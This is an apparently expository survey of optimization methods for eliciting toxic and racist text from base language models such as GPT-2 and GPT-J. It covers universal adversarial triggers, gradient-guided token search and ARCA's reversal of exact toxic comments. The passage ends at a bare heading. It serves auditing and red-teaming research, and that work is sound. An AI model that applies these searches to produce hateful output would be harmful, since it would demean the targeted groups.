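# Optimization objectives for eliciting harmful text from base language models

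## Base models, toxic text and the three things a search can maximize

A base language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It has had no later training to follow instructions or refuse requests. Examples include GPT-2, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), and GPT-J, a freely downloadable model with six billion parameters. Some of these models' training text is insulting, obscene or hateful, and they can produce similar text.

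Researchers look for prompts that lead to toxic text by writing them by hand, collecting them from existing documents, or running a program that tries many prompts and keeps those that raise a number, called the objective. Most of the work on base models uses one of three objectives: the probability that the model gives to toxic sentences picked in advance, the score that a toxicity classifier gives to the model's output, or a combined score for a prompt and an output that the program searches for together. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, call this work auditing because it aims to find bad behaviour before a model goes into use. They concede that an attacker could use the same tools, but judge that the added transparency outweighs the risk.

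### Next-token probabilities

A base model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each step yields 50,257 numbers that add up to one. The probability of a longer output follows by multiplication: the probability of its first token after the prompt, times the probability of its second token after the prompt and the first token, and so on. Such products soon become tiny. A ten-token sentence whose tokens each have probability 0.1 comes out at one in ten billion. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. With x for the prompt and o for an output of n tokens, the log-likelihood of the output is

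log p(o | x) = Σᵢ log p(oᵢ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to n.

If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, their product is 0.108 and the log-likelihood is about −2.2. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a more likely output. Scoring an existing text takes little compute, because one forward pass (a single run of the model over the prompt and output together) gives the probability of every output token.

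The text a model writes also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one completion. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a prompt has many possible completions. One common adjustment to sampling is a temperature below 1, which shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. Near zero, sampling behaves almost like greedy decoding. Another is nucleus sampling, which with p = 0.9 draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability is at least 90 percent.

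The probability of sampling an output doesn't determine whether greedy decoding will produce it. In the example, the output's first token has probability 0.2. If that is the highest probability at the first step, greedy decoding produces the three-token output every time. If some other token has probability 0.3 at that step, greedy decoding never produces the output. In both cases, the log-likelihood is −2.2 and plain sampling produces the output about once in nine draws.

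Jones and colleagues point out that greedy decoding must produce any output with a total probability of at least 0.5, because each token's conditional probability is then at least 0.5 and no other token can have a higher one. They also found that greedy decoding often produces outputs with a much lower probability. A search that raises an output's log-likelihood therefore pushes toward a greedy completion, but doesn't guarantee one until the output's probability reaches 0.5.

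### What a toxicity classifier does

A hundred thousand completions are too many for people to read, so researchers grade them with a toxicity classifier, a program that gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. Much of this research relies on Perspective API, a service from Alphabet's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

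Toxicity classifiers are trained on human judgments. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) describe their procedure at Jigsaw. Crowd raters label online comments "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Developers then train a neural network on many labelled comments until it approximates the raters' verdicts on comments it has not seen. According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the Perspective model at the time was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its scores were calibrated so that 0.7 can be read as a 70 percent probability of toxicity. Most researchers call a text toxic when it scores above 0.5.

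Such a cut-off produces false positives, which are harmless texts that score above it, and false negatives, which are toxic texts that score below it. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Gehman and colleagues warn that classifiers rely heavily on individual words, especially swearwords and slurs. Friendly swearing between two people is therefore likely to be a false positive, while a politely worded sentence that calls a whole people inferior is likely to be a false negative.

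The best-documented false positives are harmless sentences that mention an identity. Borkan and colleagues built simple sentences, half of them toxic, around fifty identity terms, and checked how often Perspective ranked a toxic sentence without a given term above a harmless sentence with it. For the word "homosexual", the first version ranked them correctly only 43 percent of the time, worse than chance. The sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce the problem, ranked them correctly 91 percent of the time. The opposite mistake, scoring a toxic comment about a group too low, was rare in both versions.

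High overall accuracy can hide this bias. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) compared Perspective with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites and measured an accuracy of 92 percent, but the classifier wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Accuracy is also a poor measure when the property is rare. In the full collection of 1.8 million comments that Borkan's team released, known as CivilComments, 8 percent are toxic, so a program that labeled every comment non-toxic would be right 92 percent of the time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that were toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier caught.

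### Toxic text without an attack

Gehman and colleagues measured how readily models write toxic text when nobody is trying to elicit it. In the unprompted part of their study, they gave each model only the special token that marks the start of a text, sampled 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, and scored each passage with Perspective. To estimate the worst a user might meet in n passages, they drew n of these at random, recorded the highest score, and averaged it over a thousand repetitions. They call this average the expected maximum toxicity. For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, it reached 0.65 within 100 passages, and the medium-sized version behaved much the same.

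This figure is for the worst passage in a batch, and the typical passage is harmless. With batches of 25 passages instead of 100, GPT-2's expected maximum was 0.44, and about one batch in three contained a passage that counted as toxic. If the draws are independent, that is roughly 1.6 toxic passages per hundred. The expected maximum for all five models in the study exceeded 0.5 within 100 passages, and for most it exceeded 0.9 within 1,000.

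For the prompted part, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from a public copy of the kind of web text GPT-2 learned from, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as a prompt and sampled 25 continuations. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones, and 48 percent of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. A set of 1,225 prompts drew a continuation scoring 0.9 or more from each of the five models. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but some were innocuous and ended in an opening quotation mark or the first words of a stock phrase.

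Much of this toxicity comes from the training data. Gehman and colleagues scored GPT-2's training corpus and found that 4.3 percent of its documents counted as toxic, even though OpenAI had filtered out some offensive sources. When they trained GPT-2 further on only toxic documents, its expected maximum toxicity over 25 unprompted passages rose from 0.44 to 0.80. Training it on non-toxic documents instead lowered the score to 0.30. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, such as Mistral 7B Instruct, gave fewer toxic outputs and lower maximum scores than their base versions.

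How much toxicity a study finds depends on its prompts and on how many completions it samples for each. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) tests GPT-2 Large and other models with three completions per prompt at temperature 0.1. It uses only the collection's 1,199 "challenging" prompts because toxicity on the rest was already low. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication on GPT-2, samples one completion per prompt at temperature 1. The maximum over 25 completions comes closer to a model's worst behavior than a single completion, which measures its usual behavior.

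The 0.65 also depends on Perspective's accuracy. Gehman and colleagues agreed with its judgments on 88 percent of 100 human-written documents, but on only 80 percent of 100 passages from GPT-2, the kind of text that matters here. Perspective had been trained on human comments. Jigsaw also retrained it over the years, often without notice. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same 100,000 prompts in February 2023, and the number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The published continuations of GPT-2 and the other models scored lower too. The 0.65 dates from 2020, and a newer score would probably be lower. Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

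Even so, a base model occasionally writes toxic text without being pushed to. But sampling mostly finds common outputs, and the prompts in Gehman and colleagues' collection are all fragments of sentences that people wrote. A search program can try token sequences that nobody would write, and it can look for one particular output.

### Why trying every prompt is hopeless

With 50,257 tokens to choose from at each position, there are 50,257⁶ possible six-token prompts, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸. A computer that tested a million of them per second would need about 500 trillion years to test them all.

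The usual approach is coordinate ascent, which changes one token at a time. The program starts from an arbitrary six-token prompt, picks a position, finds the token that gives the highest objective there while the other five stay fixed, and moves on to the next position. It can go through the prompt many times. Coordinate ascent can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even though a better prompt exists. It also takes a lot of computation, since testing every token at one position requires 50,257 forward passes and one round over all six requires more than 300,000.

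In other fields, an optimizer would avoid this by following the gradient, changing each input slightly in the direction that raises the objective. Tokens are discrete, so an optimizer cannot make such small changes to them.

### First-order ranking

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the slope anyway, to make a news classifier mislabel an article by changing a few of its characters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to searching for tokens to put in front of a language model's input.

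The search relies on a language model first turning every token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers. Here e(v) is the embedding of token v, and J is the objective. One step of the search at position i goes as follows.

1. The program runs the model forward on the current prompt and computes J.
2. It runs the calculation backward once. This gives the gradient g, a list of 768 numbers that tells how fast J would change if each number in the embedding at position i changed a little. The same backward pass gives the gradients for all the other positions.
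3. For every token v in the vocabulary it estimates the effect of putting v in place of the current token c. The estimate is the dot product (e(v) − e(c)) · g: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.
4. It keeps the k tokens with the highest estimates, runs the model forward on each of those k prompts, and puts the token with the highest true objective into the prompt.

The term e(c) · g is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on e(v) · g, which a single matrix multiplication computes for all 50,257 tokens. Wallace and colleagues note that this takes less compute than one forward pass in every model they considered. With k = 100, a step takes about a hundred passes instead of 50,257.

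A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings shows why the search includes an exact check. Suppose the current token's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −2). A candidate at (0, −1) differs from the current token by (−1, −1), so its estimated gain is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. A candidate at (0.4, −0.75) differs by (−0.6, −0.75), so its estimated gain is −0.3 + 1.5 = 1.2. The first candidate has the higher estimate, but the estimate is a linear approximation around the current token, and the true objective is not linear. If the exact check gives a gain of 0.4 for the first candidate and 0.9 for the second, the program picks the second.

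The check can discard a bad token that the estimate ranked too high, but a good token ranked 5,000th is missed because the program never checks it. Some misses are inevitable, since the estimate gets less accurate with distance from the current token and most tokens are far from it. Jones and colleagues reduce them by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens. When a search finds no prompt, one may therefore still exist.

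The shortcut worked well in its original setting. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed at most 10 percent of an article's characters and made their classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90 percent confidence on more than 90 percent of articles. Swapping whole words in film reviews succeeded on only 2 percent, but there they required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one. A search for prompts usually drops that restriction, so it has far more words to choose from. It does need access to the model's weights to compute the gradient.

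### Three objectives

The method leaves J open. The simplest choice takes a target set Y of toxic sentences, fixed before the search begins, and adds up their log-likelihoods:

maximize over x: Σ log p(y | x), summed over the sentences y in Y.

Wallace and colleagues used a close variant of this objective on GPT-2 in 2019, with thirty racist sentences as Y. To "reverse" GPT-2 and GPT-J, Jones and colleagues reduced Y to a single toxic comment from CivilComments and searched for a prompt that makes the model output exactly that comment. Because y is fixed, the objective is differentiable with respect to the prompt's embeddings, so first-order ranking applies directly.

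The next objective fixes no sentence in advance. The model samples its own output o, and a classifier r scores it:

maximize over x: the average of r(o), with o sampled from p(o | x).

In 2022, Perez and colleagues searched for prompts that elicit text a classifier scores as harmful, using a chatbot built on Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. Later searches on GPT-2-XL also rewarded variety among the prompts. Gradients can't pass from the classifier's score back to the prompt, because the model must choose discrete tokens before the classifier can score them. The usual solution is to train a second language model to write the prompts, with the classifier's score as its reward.

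In the joint search of Jones and colleagues the output is a variable as well:

maximize over x and o: φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The function φ scores how well a prompt x and output o match what the researchers want to find, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic output. The second term rewards pairs in which the model is likely to follow x with o, and λ sets the weight of this term. The search swaps tokens in both the prompt and the output. In addition to first-order ranking, it needs an exactly computed autoregressive term for how likely each candidate output token is given the tokens before it. Jones and colleagues ran this search on GPT-2 and GPT-J.

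## Thirty racist sentences as the target: the 2019 GPT-2 trigger

Wallace and colleagues looked for a short string of tokens, which they called a universal adversarial trigger, that would make GPT-2 write racist text whatever a user typed after it. Most of their paper deals with classifiers and question-answering systems, where a trigger succeeds if the system gives one particular wrong answer. That standard doesn't suit a language model, because a good one continues the user's text grammatically and so won't write the same sentence after every input. They instead aimed for completions similar in content to a list of racist statements.

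### From tweets to thirty sentences

Let a be the trigger, t the user's input and y a racist text. The ideal trigger makes racist texts likely on average, over all such texts and over everything a user might type:

maximize over a: the average of log p(y | a, t), over racist texts y and user inputs t.

Wallace and colleagues could not optimize over every racist output y and every user input t, so they first approximated them with racist and non-racist tweets. Later they wrote thirty racist statements by hand, about ten tokens each, and left out t, so that each target sentence directly followed the trigger. They report similar results.

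Dropping the user inputs greatly reduces computation, since the search scores only thirty texts instead of the 30,000 pairs that a thousand inputs and thirty targets would give. It also removes the only part of the objective that concerns what a user types. The search therefore optimizes for a trigger that works on its own, and any effect on text that follows the trigger is a by-product.

### The search

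The model was the smallest GPT-2, which the paper lists at 117 million parameters. OpenAI later corrected the count to 124 million. The program starts with a trigger of six copies of the token "a". It puts the trigger in front of each target sentence in a batch, computes the loss on the target tokens, and averages the gradient over the batch, so a token that helps one sentence but hurts the others scores poorly.

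The program then goes through the trigger repeatedly from left to right, replacing one token at a time by first-order ranking. With 100 candidates for each of the six positions, one pass takes 600 evaluations of the batch.

The general method also includes beam search, which keeps several candidate triggers at each step because a swap that looks second-best at first may lead to a better trigger later. A beam of five considerably improved the attacks on question-answering systems but made little difference for classifiers. For GPT-2 the beam size was one, so the program kept a single trigger and made the best swap each time. Wallace and colleagues had few graphics processors, and they suspect that larger settings would give better triggers.

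When the program writes its six chosen tokens out as text, GPT-2's tokenizer may split that text into different tokens. The program therefore converts the trigger to text and tokenizes it again after each swap. With triggers this short, the problem rarely affected the search.

Wallace and colleagues also tried several random starting points for their searches. The final losses were about equal, so they concluded that many effective triggers exist. The trigger they published for GPT-2 is probably one of many.

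### log(1 − p) against −log p

According to the paper's text, the search maximizes the likelihood of the racist outputs, but its printed loss formula is not the usual one for this. For a target token with probability p, the usual loss is −log p, while the printed loss is log(1 − p). Minimizing either loss favors a higher p, but the two weight tokens differently.

A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives the probabilities. With this rule, a small increase in a token's logit z changes its probability at the rate p(1 − p). The chain rule gives the slopes of the two losses:

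- for −log p, the slope with respect to z is −(1 − p);
- for log(1 − p), the slope with respect to z is −p.

Lowering the loss therefore pushes the target token's logit up with strength 1 − p under the usual loss and p under the printed loss.

| Probability of the target token | Push with −log p | Push with log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

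Suppose a target sentence contains one token with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.001. The gradient of −log p with respect to a token's logit is about ten times as large for the unlikely token, while the gradient of log(1 − p) is 900 times as large for the likely one.

A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so neglecting the unlikely tokens can leave the whole sentence unlikely. Suppose trigger A gives the two tokens of a target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, while trigger B gives them 0.3 each. The whole target then has probability 0.0009 after A and 0.09 after B. The usual loss is 7.0 for A and 2.4 for B, so minimizing it selects B. The printed loss is −2.3 for A and −0.7 for B, so minimizing it selects A, even though the target is a hundred times less likely after A than after B.

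The printed loss also has no lower bound. As p approaches 1, log(1 − p) falls towards minus infinity, so a single nearly certain token can outweigh everything else in the list. Such tokens are common in ordinary text, because the first half of a stock phrase often makes the second half almost certain.

The search is unlikely to have used this formula. According to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the released GPT-2 code uses the version of the model from HuggingFace, a company that distributes models and the software to run them. That version has a built-in loss, the ordinary −log p, although a script can define its own. The trigger's success is also evidence against the formula, because most openings of a racist sentence start out improbable, and log(1 − p) would have given the search almost no gradient for them. A misprint is the best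 explanation. *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star* (Heidenreich and Williams, 2021) prints the same formula, but it adopted the whole setup from the 2019 paper, so it isn't independent evidence.

### What GPT-2 wrote

The search returned six tokens that read as four words. Three are meaningless fragments run together, and the fourth names a racial group. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-2 this trigger alone and drew 100 samples, choosing each token from the model's ten most probable (top-k sampling with k = 10). They classified the samples by hand and judged 98 percent to be racial or offensive and 63 percent to be explicitly racist.

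The percentages in the appendix's detailed breakdown add up to 110: 63 percent racist, 20 percent racial but not explicitly racist, 25 percent offensive but not racist, and 2 percent neither. The 2 percent is consistent with the 98 percent in the main text. If the 63 percent is also right, the two middle categories should total 35 percent, not 45. The error doesn't affect the main claim, but the middle figures are too unreliable to quote.

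The labels are open to dispute, and Wallace and colleagues call such judgments highly subjective. One of the samples they print as explicitly racist is an invented news report about a politician's remarks, which another reader might have labeled merely racial. They report no second opinion on the labels.

The control prompt was only the trigger's last word, the name of the group. Two of 100 samples contained explicit racism, so the mention of a group can't account for the 63 percent.

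The same trigger worked on the next larger GPT-2, with 345 million parameters, although the search had never used that model's gradients. Of 100 samples from the larger model, 58 percent were explicitly racist, 18 percent racial and 21 percent offensive, and the text was more fluent than the smaller model's. Both models were trained on the same data, so the transfer suggests that the trigger depends on something in that data rather than on a quirk of one model's weights.

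Two comparisons are missing. All the counted samples came from the trigger alone, so the 63 percent figure does not measure how often the trigger works when a user's text follows it. For GPT-2, the evidence that the trigger is "universal" is a handful of printed examples. The only control was the trigger's last word. Gehman and colleagues' results with toxic web prompts suggest that an ordinary hostile sentence written by a person might have worked as well as the trigger. The experiment shows that a search can find a string that works, but not that a search is needed to get racist text from GPT-2.

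### Thirty sentences in, a hundred others out

The search measured the likelihood of thirty particular sentences, not whether the model writes racist text, and the researchers then judged a hundred different sentences that GPT-2 generated. The search could therefore have made its targets much more likely while GPT-2 went on writing harmless text. For example, if a ten-token target starts with a probability of 0.01 per token, its total probability is 10⁻²⁰. A trigger that triples the probability of every token makes the sentence 59,000 times as likely, but at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, it almost certainly won't turn up even in a trillion samples.

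The search could find a trigger that makes the endings of the target sentences more likely but never leads the model to begin such a sentence. When the program computes the probability of a sentence's fifth token, it gives the model the first four target tokens. If those tokens have already begun to insult a group, the next insulting word is likely with or without a trigger. During sampling, the model has to generate the first four tokens itself.

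GPT-2 wrote racist openings and endings of its own. The six-token trigger is too short to encode this content. Each token is one of 50,257 possibilities, so it carries at most 15.6 bits of information, and six tokens carry at most 94 bits. The thirty target sentences have about 300 tokens, or about 1,200 bits at a rough four bits per token for English text. The trigger can only put the model in a state where such text is likely, and the model must have already learned that state from its training data.

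The main finding is therefore the generalization. The thirty sentences were all racist, and raising the likelihood of all of them at once raised the likelihood of racist text in general. An auditor of a base language model can therefore use a short list of examples to represent a whole category of text, and a program can search for that category without a classifier. The result is also evidence that GPT-2 does not store racist sentences as isolated memories, since raising the likelihood of thirty would then have had no effect on the others.

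### Taking the trigger apart

Wallace and colleagues could explain some of their other triggers. One of their classifiers predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and single words such as "nobody" caused errors almost every time. Those words appear mostly in contradictions in the training data, and the classifier had learned to associate them with contradiction. They have no comparable explanation for the GPT-2 trigger, which they call nonsensical.

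Four years later, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) took up the question with the same trigger in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*. They found that the trigger also worked on OPT-350M, an open model from Meta, and then altered the trigger to see what its effect depends on. They don't name the model for these tests, but it was probably OPT-350M, which they had used just before. They warn that these results come from one trigger and may not hold for others.

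Their first test removed words from the left of the trigger, leaving the group name at the end, and drew ten samples for each shortened version. Racist samples became rarer with each deletion, though some remained, and the group name alone failed to elicit them, as it had in 2019. The nonsense words therefore contribute to the effect, but no single one accounts for all of it.

They also tried all 24 orderings of the four words. Five of the six orderings that ended in the group name gave coherent racist text, but only one of the other eighteen did. The order of the three nonsense words hardly mattered. Reordering the words also changes how the tokenizer splits them, so the model often received different tokens from the ones the search had found, but the trigger could still work.

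The last test replaced the group name at the end of the trigger. When the new name was another racial or religious group, the model wrote racist text about that group, as Wallace and colleagues had already noticed. Nationalities worked as well, although the thirty target sentences mentioned none. The trigger doesn't seem to work by containing pieces of the target text, since offensive words from the target sentences didn't reliably lead to offensive text when put in the same position. Of 100 random English words put there, five did, including "atheist", which also names a group of people.

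In a simple interpretation consistent with these results, the nonsense words act as the opening of a hostile remark and the last word identifies its target. The question-answering triggers of 2019 behaved similarly. When Wallace and colleagues replaced only the answer inside a trigger, the trigger kept most of its success rate and sometimes became more successful.

Subhash and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. The lists of 768 numbers that GPT-2 computes for a text can be treated as points in space, where texts with similar meaning tend to lie near one another. They suggest that the trigger lies in the region of racist text. To test this, they made ten sets of sentences. One set held the trigger and three variants with other group names, another held the target sentences, and a third held racist sentences that the search had never used. ChatGPT wrote the other seven, which included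 random sentences, positive sentences about several groups, and sentences about climate change. They averaged GPT-2's final-layer numbers over each sentence and compressed the results with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbors together. The trigger, the targets and the unseen racist sentences clustered together, apart from the rest. The pattern held for a range of settings, with up to 250 dimensions and four distance measures.

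The test has three weaknesses. None of the ten groups contained failed triggers or random six-token strings, so the test can't show whether working triggers are nearer to racist text than failed ones. The harmless sentences all came from ChatGPT and the racist ones from elsewhere, so part of the separation may reflect style. And a search for a string that makes racist sentences likely will tend to select one that the model represents similarly to racist text, so this similarity may not explain why the trigger works.

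Subhash and colleagues repeated the analysis with a trigger for flat-Earth claims and one against vaccination. These triggers also lay close to their target sentences, but they lay close to sentences arguing the opposite too. They didn't reliably produce the intended view, and some of the text that followed them defended vaccines or a round Earth. The region seems to correspond to a subject, including both sides of an argument about it.

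### The same search with other lists

Heidenreich and Williams had measured this in 2021, using the search settings of the 2019 experiment but replacing its list of target sentences. For each of four topics, they wrote one list of ten sentences supporting a claim, one opposing it, and one mixing the two. They generated 50 triggers per list, drew 20 samples from GPT-2 for each trigger, and marked by hand whether each sample was on topic and which side it took. In total, they used 600 triggers and 12,000 samples, compared with one trigger and 100 samples for the smallest model in 2019. The table gives the percentage of samples on topic for the supporting, mixed and opposing lists, in that order.

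| Topic | Average of 50 triggers | Best trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 88 / 83 / 85 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Climate change | 85 / 86 / 73 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory | 17 / 50 / 39 | 50 / 95 / 90 |
| Flat Earth | 17 / 19 / 6 | 75 / 70 / 55 |

On broad topics, almost any list gave a working trigger. On narrow ones, the average trigger usually failed, though a few did well. Heidenreich and Williams take their results to mean that many topics may be easy to trigger. That's fair for vaccination and climate change. Finding a good flat-Earth trigger takes some luck, and the best of 50 triggers, with 20 samples each, will look somewhat better than it is. Because the best triggers did better than the average, a failed search is weak evidence about the model. Someone who had run the flat-Earth search once would probably have concluded that GPT-2 could produce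 little text on the subject.

The list had much less influence on which side the text took. Climate triggers tended to give text that accepts human-made climate change, even when the list denied it, and vaccination triggers tended to give text against vaccines, even when the list defended them. An opposing list weakened these tendencies but didn't reverse them on average. The list had somewhat more control on the two conspiracy topics, though there were far fewer on-topic samples. So for the broad topics, the list sets the subject, but what the text says about it depends largely on the model's training data. The 2019 trigger may therefore have worked easily because GPT-2 tended towards racist text once the trigger had set the subject. The same method might do worse at eliciting a harmful view that the training data mostly opposes.

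Other reproductions are less detailed. *universal adversarial triggers* (2020), a blog post from OpenAI's Scholars program, reports without figures that its author reproduced all the 2019 results, including text generation, and that triggers also worked on GPT-3, a much larger successor of GPT-2, with slightly lower success.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, say that they obtained similar triggers and accuracy "for all the different tasks", but their figures cover only two kinds of classifier. On film reviews, three added words cut the accuracy on positive reviews from 91 percent to 9 percent. The 2019 experiment cut it from 86 to 29 percent, but Wallace and colleagues had barred words that express a sentiment, since an insult placed in front of a good review easily makes it look bad. The 2026 triggers consist largely of such words. Random candidates,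 with the best chosen by loss, brought accuracy down to 11 percent, so the gradient added little on this task. The experiments use GPT-2 only to check whether a trigger reads like English. The paper therefore confirms that the search works on classifiers but provides no evidence about racist text from a language model. The best evidence for the GPT-2 result remains the work of Heidenreich and Williams, who tested the method on other topics but didn't repeat the count of racist samples.

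### Harms that nobody put on the list

A target set narrows the search from harmful text in general to text that resembles the listed sentences, so whoever writes the list has to think of the harm first. A trigger that leads to threats, private data or medical nonsense doesn't raise the objective unless the set includes sentences of that kind. In the 2021 experiment, every new topic needed new lists and a new search.

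A search can also elicit harms that aren't among its targets. *Universal adversarial triggers* reports that triggers optimized for racist and sexist text often produced homophobic and ableist text too, which extends the generalization that made the 2019 trigger work. But the search objective doesn't reward these other harms, so an auditor finds them only by reading the samples. The best example is in a footnote in Heidenreich and Williams, which describes an experiment where GPT-2 wrote out a link to a private person's Facebook page, although none of the searches targeted web addresses or personal information.

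## One exact toxic comment as the target: reversing GPT-2 and GPT-J

Wallace and colleagues judged their trigger by reading samples and deciding whether each one was racist. In 2023, Jones and colleagues used a test that doesn't require this judgment. They picked one toxic comment and searched for a prompt that makes the model write exactly that comment under greedy decoding, so running the model once is enough to check the result. They call this reversing the model, because a language model normally goes from prompt to output and they start from the output.

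### The comments and the ban on copying

The targets came from the CivilComments training set. Jones and colleagues kept the comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic and used only the shortest: 68 comments of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. These 992 comments are less than 1 percent of the toxic comments in the collection, and most are bare insults, swearwords or short phrases. The results provide little evidence about whole sentences like the ten-token targets of 2019.

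The models were GPT-2 Large, with 762 million parameters, and GPT-J, with six billion. For each comment, the program looked for prompts of two to eight tokens. It ran five times, each with a different random seed, which determines the starting prompt and the program's other random choices.

With a single target comment o*, the objective is log p(o* | x), where x is the prompt. The program changes the prompt by coordinate ascent and stops as soon as greedy decoding produces o*. If that hasn't happened after 50 passes through the prompt, the run counts as a failure.

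Language models tend to continue a repetition, so the easiest way to make one write a comment is to put the comment in the prompt. To rule this out, Jones and colleagues required that the prompt and output share no token. They also excluded near-copies. A prompt token of more than three letters may not be the beginning of an output token or start with all but the last letter of one. If the output is "garbage", the prompt may not contain "garb", "garbage" or any other token that starts with "garbag".

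A few prompts still copy the target despite the rule. One published prompt for "hush" contains the same word in capitals, probably because the tokenizer splits the capitalized word differently. The rule also allows synonyms, so many of the prompts use one insult to elicit another.

### Gradients at random tokens

Jones and colleagues built the optimizer ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent) for this work. The autoregressive part helps choose output tokens, so it has no effect when the output is fixed. The randomized part modifies first-order ranking.

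Ordinary first-order ranking computes the gradient at the token that currently stands at position i. ARCA instead puts k random tokens v₁, …, vₖ in that position, one at a time, and computes the gradient for each. It then ranks every token v in the vocabulary by

e(v) · (g₁ + … + gₖ) / k,

where gⱼ is the gradient of log p(o* | x) at position i when vⱼ stands there. Jones and colleagues used 32 random tokens, which the model can process together as one batch. The exact check then covers the 32 best-ranked tokens.

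A one-dimensional toy example shows how this can help. Suppose four tokens have embeddings 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the objective at embedding z is z² − z. Its values at the four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 6, so the token at 3 is best. If the current token is at 0, the slope there is −1, and the ordinary ranking puts the token at 3 last. An exact check of only the top one or two candidates would miss it. The slopes at 1 and 2 are 1 and 3, and their average, 2, puts the token at 3 first.

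In one dimension, the average slope between two points multiplied by the distance between them is exactly the change in the function. But if the best replacement is close to the current token, the gradient at the current token is a better guide than an averaged gradient.

Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps by making the estimate less noisy and by describing the objective better across the whole vocabulary. Their evidence that it helps is a comparison with another optimizer.

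### ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA

AutoPrompt, an older method, also changes one token at a time, checks 32 candidates exactly and stops after 50 iterations, but it ranks the candidates with a single gradient at the current token. When the output is fixed, averaging gradients is the only difference that can affect the ranking, so comparing the two methods is a fair test of averaging.

GBDA, which comes from research on fooling text classifiers, assigns a probability to every vocabulary token at each position of the prompt. It adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps, then takes the most probable token at each position. A likely weakness is that a mixture of tokens can score well when none of them does so alone. Jones and colleagues gave GBDA 200 steps and counted eight parallel attempts as one run to make the amount of computation comparable.

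On both models, ARCA nearly always did best, and its lead was largest on the longer outputs. On three-token outputs, every method failed more often than it succeeded. GBDA succeeded in less than 1 percent of its three-token runs on GPT-2, and it found hardly any prompts for GPT-J.

The search takes little compute. On a single graphics processor, ARCA took an average of 1.9 seconds to find a prompt for a one-token output, 9.2 seconds for two tokens and 11.5 seconds for three. (The paper labels the first figure "length 2" as well, apparently by mistake.) GBDA took about 20 seconds regardless of length. No ARCA run lasted more than a minute, so one attempt at each of the 992 comments would take at most 17 hours on one processor.

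### The normalized success rate

An optimizer's success rate can be low partly because some comments may have no prompt that produces them. Jones and colleagues therefore also report a normalized success rate, which excludes every comment for which no run of any optimizer found a prompt. For three-token outputs on GPT-2, the normalized rate averaged over prompt lengths was 58 percent for ARCA, 29 percent for AutoPrompt and 4 percent for GBDA.

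In an invented example, ARCA runs five times on each of 100 comments and succeeds in 116 of the 500 runs, so its plain success rate is 23 percent. If the optimizers together found prompts for 40 of the comments, the normalized rate counts only the 200 ARCA runs on those comments, so it is 116 out of 200, or 58 percent.

GBDA's actual plain rate was below 1 percent, and its normalized rate was 4 percent. This means there must be some prompt lengths at which no optimizer found a prompt for roughly three quarters or more of the three-token comments.

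An optimizer's normalized rate depends on which other optimizers are in the comparison. If the invented example included a stronger optimizer that found prompts for 20 more comments, ARCA's normalized rate would drop from 58 to 39 percent, even though ARCA's own results would be the same. Normalized rates from two papers with different sets of optimizers are therefore not comparable.

### Outputs that no prompt can produce

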